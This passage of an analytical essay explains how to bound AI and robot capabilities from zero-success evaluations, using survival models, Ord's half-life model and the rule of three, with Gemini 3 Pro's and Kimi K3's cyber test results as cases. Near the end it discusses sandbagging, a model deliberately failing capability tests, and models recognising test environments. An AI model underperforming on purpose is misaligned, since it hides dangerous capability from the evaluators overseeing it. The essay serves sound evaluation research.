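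Recording how long attempts took also made it easier to tell models apart. Comparing whole curves reliably distinguished ACT from GR00T with 25 episodes per object and from OpenPI with 30. Success rates at 30 or 60 seconds could not do so with the same data. But this advantage comes from the timing of successes, so it would not help compare two robots that never succeeded.

Kaplan–Meier curves also depend on the assumption that an attempt's stopping time is unrelated to how long success would have taken. PhAIL probably doesn't fully satisfy this, because times within an episode are strongly correlated, at about 0.7, and all the items share one time limit. A fast episode contributes many short times, while a slow one contributes a few long times before it is cut off, so the curves may make the robots look somewhat faster than they are.

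The ranking is out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by late November large language models held the top two places in its index of robot control, ahead of every model built for robots.

### Two robots with no successes

Suppose one robot works on a task for 1 minute without succeeding, and another works on it for 30 minutes without succeeding. Both have a pass rate of 0 out of 1. If success comes at a constant rate $\lambda$ per minute, the chance of seeing none by time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the upper bound on the rate is

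$$e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}$$

The first robot's rate is at most three successes per minute, so its average wait is at least 20 seconds. The second robot's rate is at most one success every ten minutes, so its average wait is at least 10 minutes. The survival model uses the second robot's 29 extra minutes of failure, which the pass rate leaves out.

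Neither result sets a longest plausible wait, and either robot might never succeed. Let $c$ be the chance that an attempt would eventually succeed if it could continue indefinitely. The chance of no success by time $t$ is then

$$P(\text{no success by } t) = (1-c) + c\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

With $c = 0$ this equals 1, so a robot that can never do the task fits both records perfectly. A capable robot with a very low $\lambda$ fits them almost as well.

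The formula also weakens the bounds. As with structural zeros, if at least 5% of attempts are doomed from the start, perhaps because the robot knocks the item out of reach, a single long failure can't rule out any success rate for the other attempts.

Restarting helps with this. Suppose half of all attempts are doomed, independently of one another. One 30-minute failure puts no lower bound on the average time the other half take to succeed, but 30 one-minute failures imply that it is at least 4.7 minutes. However, one-minute attempts provide no evidence about a task that can't be done in under two minutes, so a tester with 30 minutes might use some of the time for restarts and some for a longer run.

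To find out whether stopped attempts would have succeeded later, the tester has to let some of them continue. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) does this for software agents, measuring time in interactions such as edits and tests. Its method randomly chooses which stopped attempts to continue in a sandbox, within a fixed budget, and uses the results to improve its predictions of how many interactions new tasks will need. Because the choice is random, it doesn't favour attempts that look close to success. An attempt that still fails at the new limit is still censored, but at a later time.

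### Ord's half-life model

Survival analysis can also treat failure as the event. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far, is called the hazard. If it is constant, the chance of passing a task of length $t$ is

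$$P(\text{pass}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the half-life, the length of task that the agent passes half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of passing it. An agent that passes half of one-hour tasks would pass a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour ones. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many steps, and the agent must get all of them right.

PhAIL measures how long the robot has been working, and a longer time is a worse result. Ord's model instead measures time by how long the task would take a person, and an agent that lasts longer before failing does better. If an agent spends an hour on a one-minute task and fails, the failure still counts as happening within the first minute in Ord's model.

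The direction of the censoring also differs. A failed one-minute task shows only that the agent failed before the one-minute mark, so the failure time is left-censored. A passed task shows that the failure would have come later. If an agent passes nothing, its results therefore put an upper bound on its half-life, whereas the results of a robot that never succeeds put a lower bound on its waiting time.

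Suppose an agent makes eight independent attempts at a one-minute task and fails them all. With $h$ in minutes, the upper bound is

$$\bigl(1 - 2^{-1/h}\bigr)^8 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2^{-1/h} = 0.312 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = 0.596$$

The agent's chance of passing is at most 31%, and its half-life is at most 36 seconds. METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1 would turn the same 31% into a 50% horizon of at most 27 seconds.

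### If the hazard changes

The Weibull model lets the hazard rise or fall as the task goes on:

$$P(\text{pass}) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When the shape $\kappa$ is 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard falls during a task if $\kappa$ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The half-life here is only the task length with a 50% pass rate. Unless $\kappa$ is 1, the agent's chance of surviving each further stretch of that length is not constant.

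The table shows what the eight failures imply for different shapes, still assuming independent attempts.

| Shape, $\kappa$ | Upper bound on the half-life | Upper bound on the chance of passing a ten-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 15 seconds | 6.5% |
| 0.6 | 25 seconds | 1.0% |
| 1 | 36 seconds | 0.0009% |
| 2 | 46 seconds | almost 0% |
| Unknown | 60 seconds | 31% |

A hazard that falls during a task lowers the upper bound on the half-life, as a shallow slope did for METR's time horizon, but it leaves more chance of passing long tasks. If the tester doesn't know how the hazard changes over time, they can conclude only that the half-life is no longer than the task, and the upper limit on the pass rate is no lower for a ten-minute task than for a one-minute task.

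The constant-hazard model fits real agents only roughly. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. The model predicts that the task length an agent can handle 80% of the time is 32% of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% length of 15 minutes and a half-life of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25%. Human results fit less well. People passed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so the model predicts a 6% pass rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

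Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape below 1 for every model. The shape was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people. After seeing these results, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard.

But the Weibull curve isn't clearly better than METR's logistic one. Hamilton found that each curve was the better fit for seven language models, and METR (2026) found that the two predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about equally well. The curves differ most for tasks far from the 50% point. Ord notes that the Weibull estimate of the task length for 99% reliability is a twentieth of the logistic one. When an agent has failed everything, its tasks are also far from its 50% point, at the other end of the curve, so good fits in the middle are little help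 in choosing which curve to use for it.

### Differences between tasks of the same length

An agent's pass rate can decline more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict, even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 100 minutes on the other half, with a constant hazard in each group. It passes 56% of 20-minute tasks overall. A single constant hazard for all tasks would then predict a 31% pass rate at 40 minutes, but the agent passes 41% because a larger share of its successes on longer tasks comes from the easier group. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

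In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's logistic curve can always come from such a mixture when its slope is 1 or less. If the slope is below 1, constant, falling and rising hazards can all produce the same curve, so more single attempts at more tasks would not show which kind is present.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant or rising. If every task has a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to pass a 30-minute task twice as to pass a similar 60-minute task once, even when tasks differ in difficulty. If the hazard rises, the single task with the same chance of success is less than twice as long as the repeated one. For METR's strongest agents, Zhao's median estimates imply that it is about 1.3 times as long in the original data and 1.4 times as long in the 2026 data, which suggests a rising hazard.

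In the newer data, nine of the ten strongest agents showed a statistically clear rise, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The analysis also assumes that a long task resembles a short one continued for longer, but difficulty might increase faster than human completion times suggest. Testing this would require the same task at several lengths.

An agent that fails everything provides no double passes to compare, so the tester has to take the shape from other agents' results. The tester also needs to know how strongly the results of repeated attempts agree. If a task is unusually hard for its length, all eight attempts are likely to fail. Nguyen and Fithian allow for some agreement even after estimating each task's difficulty, because an agent can be unusually good or bad at a particular task.

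The following bounds use Ord's formula for the average pass rate on one-minute tasks and let the chance of passing vary between tasks according to a beta distribution.

| Correlation between attempts | Upper bound on the half-life after eight failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36 seconds |
| 0.1 | 47 seconds |
| 0.5 | 2.7 minutes |
| 0.64 | 4.4 minutes |
| 1 | 13.5 minutes |

METR assumed a correlation of 0.1 in one of its alternative fits, but the actual correlation across tasks of the same length may be much higher. A logistic slope of 0.8 and Zhao's median estimate for all the agents in the 2026 data give a correlation of 0.64 for tasks that an agent passes half the time. In Zhao's model, the correlation is higher still for longer tasks. At a correlation of 1, the seven repeats add no information beyond the first failure. Eight failures on eight unrelated one-minute tasks would bring the bound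 back to 36 seconds.

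## Zero successes in dangerous-capability tests

AI companies and government institutes test whether models could do serious harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks. A score of zero is good news here, and a company may cite it as a reason to release the model. The zero can show that the model would rarely succeed at similar tasks, but drawing conclusions about a real attack takes further assumptions. The bounds below are new calculations unless credited to a source.

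### Gemini 3 Pro and complete cyberattacks

Google DeepMind compares its models with Critical Capability Levels, the abilities at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the first cybersecurity level if its help with high-impact attacks is enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. DeepMind also sets a lower alert threshold to flag models that may be close to the critical level.

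Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two sets of cyber challenges. The first, v1, has 50 challenges, each covering a single task, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) for a known vulnerability. Twelve of them are rated hard. The second, v2, has 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks. One might require a model to gather information, exploit a flaw, map the network and then exploit another flaw.

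The model could run commands and scripts and search the web. Google DeepMind reports 75 attempts per challenge for Gemini 3 Pro and counted a challenge as solved if at least one succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard v1 challenges and none of the 13 v2 challenges.

The v1 score put the model above the alert threshold. Google DeepMind took the v2 score, which it called preliminary, as confirmation that the model was still below the critical level. It released the model with safeguards against misuse.

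It is unclear how long the score on the v2 challenges stayed at zero. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card from February, reports that the model had greater cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro but remained below the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), from May, reaches the same conclusion about a smaller model. Neither card states how many v2 challenges the model solved.

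Scores on the 12 hard v1 challenges rose quickly from zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none, Gemini 2.5 models solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Changes in the testing may explain some of the increase. Gemini 2.0 Flash had only 10 to 30 attempts at each challenge, and Gemini 3 Pro also had better tools and more steps per attempt. Google DeepMind warns that these changes prevent a strict comparison between models.

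### Kimi K3 and browser exploits

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

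ExploitBench records how far a model gets with each vulnerability. Early milestones include reproducing a crash, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3 reached the last milestone on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, also never reached it.

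The easier milestones separated the two Chinese models, with Kimi K3 scoring 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scoring 24%. UK AISI and CAISI could therefore use a method inspired by item response theory to place Kimi K3 on a scale of cyber ability, but the estimate had a wide margin of error because they had only one benchmark for the model.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models. But in a separate test, a simulated attack on a corporate network with no active defenders, it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. They judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access.

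### The zero-event bound

Suppose a model has the same chance $p$ of success in each of $n$ independent trials. It fails them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Chang (2026) emphasises in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* that no number of failures can prove that success is impossible. The upper bound on the probability of success shrinks as $n$ grows but never reaches zero.

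A simpler version is the rule of three. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, and $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials, all failed | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 13 | 20.6% | 23.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 41 | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

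The rule of three slightly overstates the bound, so it is cautious. The ability bound of −1.82 for the 20 programming problems corresponds to a pass rate of 13.9%, the figure for 20 trials.

Kimi K3 failed all 41 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 7.0% on its chance of achieving code execution with a similar V8 vulnerability. The leading models succeeded 49% of the time. If that 49% is exact, Kimi K3's odds of success are at least 12 times lower than theirs, which supports the conclusion that it was well behind.

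*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the bound to harmful outputs. If a model gives no harmful response to 520 prompts, the number in the benchmark AdvBench, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model whose true rate is one in a thousand would still have a 59.4% chance of giving no harmful response, and the tester would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%. The 520 prompts are good evidence against more common harms, because a model with a true rate of 1% would have only a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful response.

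These figures describe how often a model produces harmful outputs, but a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, so capability testers try to prevent refusals. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, turned off the safeguards around the US models they tested. The formula is the same for both kinds of test, but $p$ is the rate of harmful behaviour in the first kind and the rate of success when the model tries the task in a capability test.

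The tester should also set the number of trials in advance. Suppose a tester wants 59 failures in a row, which would put the bound just under 5%, and starts counting again after every success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would eventually produce such a run, after about 390 trials on average. For testers who decide when to stop as results come in, Chang recommends confidence sequences, which remain valid whenever testing stops.

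### Tasks and attempts

If Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each of the 13 v2 challenges, it failed 975 times. Counting every attempt, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its success rate, but counting each challenge as one failure gives an exact bound of 21%. The 0.3% bound would be valid only if the attempts were independent and had the same chance of success, but a model's attempts at one task usually end the same way, as they did in METR's data.

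In a simpler example, a model fails all 30 attempts at each of 10 tasks. Pooling the 300 failures gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on its success rate. But suppose the model always solves some tasks and never solves others. If it can solve a share $\pi$ of all similar tasks, a random sample of ten will contain none it can solve with probability $(1-\pi)^{10}$. This probability is 5% when $\pi$ is 25.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the share of similar tasks it can solve is about 26%.

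Most models fall between these extremes, solving some tasks on only a fraction of their attempts. If the model succeeds with probability $r$ on each attempt at a solvable task, and these attempts are independent, the probability of 300 failures is

$$\left[1 - \pi\left(1 - (1-r)^{30}\right)\right]^{10}$$

Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the share of solvable tasks for each value of $r$. Multiplying that share by $r$ gives the average success rate per attempt across all similar tasks.

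| Success rate on solvable tasks | Upper bound on the share of solvable tasks | Average success rate at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 26% |
| 10% | 27% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 33% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 1.0% |

The pooled bound of 1% is correct in the bottom row, where nearly every task has the same low success rate. In the top row, the average success rate could be 26 times higher. Repeated attempts still help the tester find tasks that the model solves only occasionally. With one attempt at each of the 10 tasks, the tester could not rule out a 10% success rate on every similar task.

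For the v2 challenges, the 21% bound applies to the share of similar challenges that Gemini 3 Pro could solve reliably. If the 75 attempts were independent, they limit its chance of solving each tested challenge to 3.9% per attempt. The 21% bound assumes that the 13 challenges resemble a random sample of the attacks of interest. Google DeepMind chose the skills to test using threat intelligence and expert advice, which may make the challenges more relevant but doesn't make them a random sample.

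Published results don't always distinguish tasks from attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* criticises the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card did not say how many of those were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users. The paper also warns that when an expert tries 100 prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last response, they count as one trial rather than 100.

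Repeating one task many times gives little information about a model's ability on other tasks. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports results on Cooling Tower, UK AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not complete it, and neither had any earlier model, but a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts. If GPT-5.5 also had ten attempts, its success rate on this simulation could be as high as 26%. The difference between the two models is also uncertain. If they were equally capable and had three successes in 20 attempts between them, Mythos would have all three about 11% of the time.

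### Carrying the bound to a harder task

The zero-event bound applies to tasks like those in the test. To say something about a harder task, the tester needs a bound on ability. In the example of the 20 programming problems, all of difficulty 0, failing every one ruled out abilities above −1.82. Suppose that a task that would cause real harm, the threat task, has a difficulty of +2. The Rasch model then gives

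$$P(\text{success}) \le \frac{1}{1+\exp(1.82+2)} = 2.1\%$$

The two extra logits of difficulty lower the upper bound from 13.9% on the test items to 2.1% on the threat task. At 99% confidence, the bound on the threat task is 3.4%.

This calculation assumes that the threat task is harder than the test, that a single ability determines performance on both, and that the slopes are known. It also assumes that the model made a full effort, with the same tools and number of attempts that an attacker would use. The table shows how the 2.1% changes when one of these assumptions fails.

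| Change to the example | Upper bound on success at the threat task |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.1% |
| The threat task's difficulty is −1 | 31% |
| The model is two logits better at the threat task's skills than at the test's | 14% |
| Every task has a slope of 0.5 | 5.6% |
| Only the threat task has a slope of 0.5 | 13% |
| The attacker can make 100 independent attempts | 89% |
| The model has a 5% chance of deliberately failing the whole test | none |

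The difficulty of the threat task is open to dispute in Gemini 3 Pro's case. A complete attack is harder than any one of its stages, but Google DeepMind's critical level concerns help for human attackers, who could do some of the stages themselves. If a v2 challenge has four equally difficult, independent stages, a 3.9% chance of completing all four implies a 44% chance of completing each one. An attacker who needed help with only one stage might therefore get it from a model that had failed the whole challenge 75 times.

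Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the hard v1 challenges, which suggests that it could help with parts of an attack despite scoring 0 out of 13 on complete attacks. Google DeepMind took such partial help into account. It asked experts to estimate the cost of each stage of past attacks and how much AI could reduce it, and experts reviewed the test results before it reached a conclusion. That conclusion depends heavily on the experts' judgement, because the zero score doesn't put an upper limit on partial help.

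Kimi K3's results give reason to doubt that a single ability covers all cyber tasks. The model never achieved code execution in 41 attempts to exploit a browser component, but it once completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A tester who had seen only the 41 failures and assumed the longer attack was harder would have underestimated the model.

The slopes have to come from other models, as they would for METR's time horizons, and we can't tell from the failures whether the model was trying. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in all its tests and found no examples. In some tests, though, the model recognized that it was in an artificial environment. These results make sandbagging less likely, but the 95% bound holds only if the probability of sandbagging is below 5%.

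An attacker may also have more attempts or better tools than the tester. If a model has a 0.3% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, it has an 80% chance of failing 75 attempts in a row, but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Extra attempts would usually help less than this, because attempts at one target are rarely independent and real defenders may notice repeated failures. A larger computing budget can also help the attacker. UK AISI found that performance in its simulated attacks was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

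### Ruling out danger and giving warning

To argue that a model is incapable of some harm, a company needs only an upper bound on the model's success rate. Suppose the company has good reason to believe that the model would be dangerous only if it could complete the threat task at least 10% of the time. An upper bound of 2.1% is then enough, if the conditions for the calculation hold.

Under Google DeepMind's rules, if the company can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards. A model's failing every task can help rule the level out, provided the tasks are relevant and work properly.

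The strength of that evidence depends on how a dangerous model would have done on the same test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends using a model known to have the capability as a positive control. Suppose a dangerous model would pass a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A failure then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the safe model would instead pass 85% of the time, a failure lowers the odds by only a third.

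The leading US models achieved code execution on about half of the tasks, so they serve as a positive control for Kimi K3's score of zero. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro doesn't mention any model or person passing a v2 challenge. Google DeepMind checked samples of transcripts for bugs in its test environments, but readers still can't tell how many v2 challenges a dangerous model would solve.

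An upper bound on a model's ability is not enough to warn of approaching danger. Google DeepMind describes a "safety buffer" between the alert threshold and the critical level. If a model is below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing won't reach the critical level. This assumption depends on how far the current model is from the critical level and how fast models are improving.

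In the example, the all-fail result puts the model at least 3.8 logits short of an even chance at the threat task. If developers knew that models improved by less than that between tests, they could conclude that the next model would also fall short of an even chance. But they can't tell from a series of zeros how fast models are improving. The table shows five successive models, each three logits better than the last, on the same 20 problems and threat task.

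| Ability | Average passes out of 20 | Chance of failing all 20 | Success on the threat task |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.0006% |
| −7 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.01% |
| −4 | 0.4 | 70% | 0.2% |
| −1 | 5.4 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| +2 | 17.6 | almost 0% | 50% |

About two-thirds of the time, the first three models would all score zero. The developer would see no progress, then see about five passes, and the next model would have an even chance of completing the threat task. The models would have improved steadily throughout, but the test could measure this only near the end.

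Real scores have also risen quickly after a slow start. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that most models scored below 25% on Cybench, a widely used set of cybersecurity challenges, through late 2024. By November 2025 the top score was 82%.

Easier tasks can give an earlier warning. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all 12 hard v1 challenges, but it solved six of the eight easy ones and four of the 28 medium ones, so its developers could roughly estimate its ability. Gemini 3 Pro's many successes on v1 triggered the cyber alert. Its score of zero on v2 supported only the separate claim that it had not yet reached the critical level.

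Gemini 3 Pro's ability therefore lies somewhere between the two sets of challenges, just as GPT-3.5's lay between METR's shortest tasks and its longer ones. Google DeepMind could narrow this range by publishing how many stages of each v2 challenge the model completed. In UK AISI and CAISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the most capable US models step 28.5. The steps may not be equally difficult, so these numbers don't measure how far apart the models are in ability, but evaluators can use them to detect progress before any model completes the attack.
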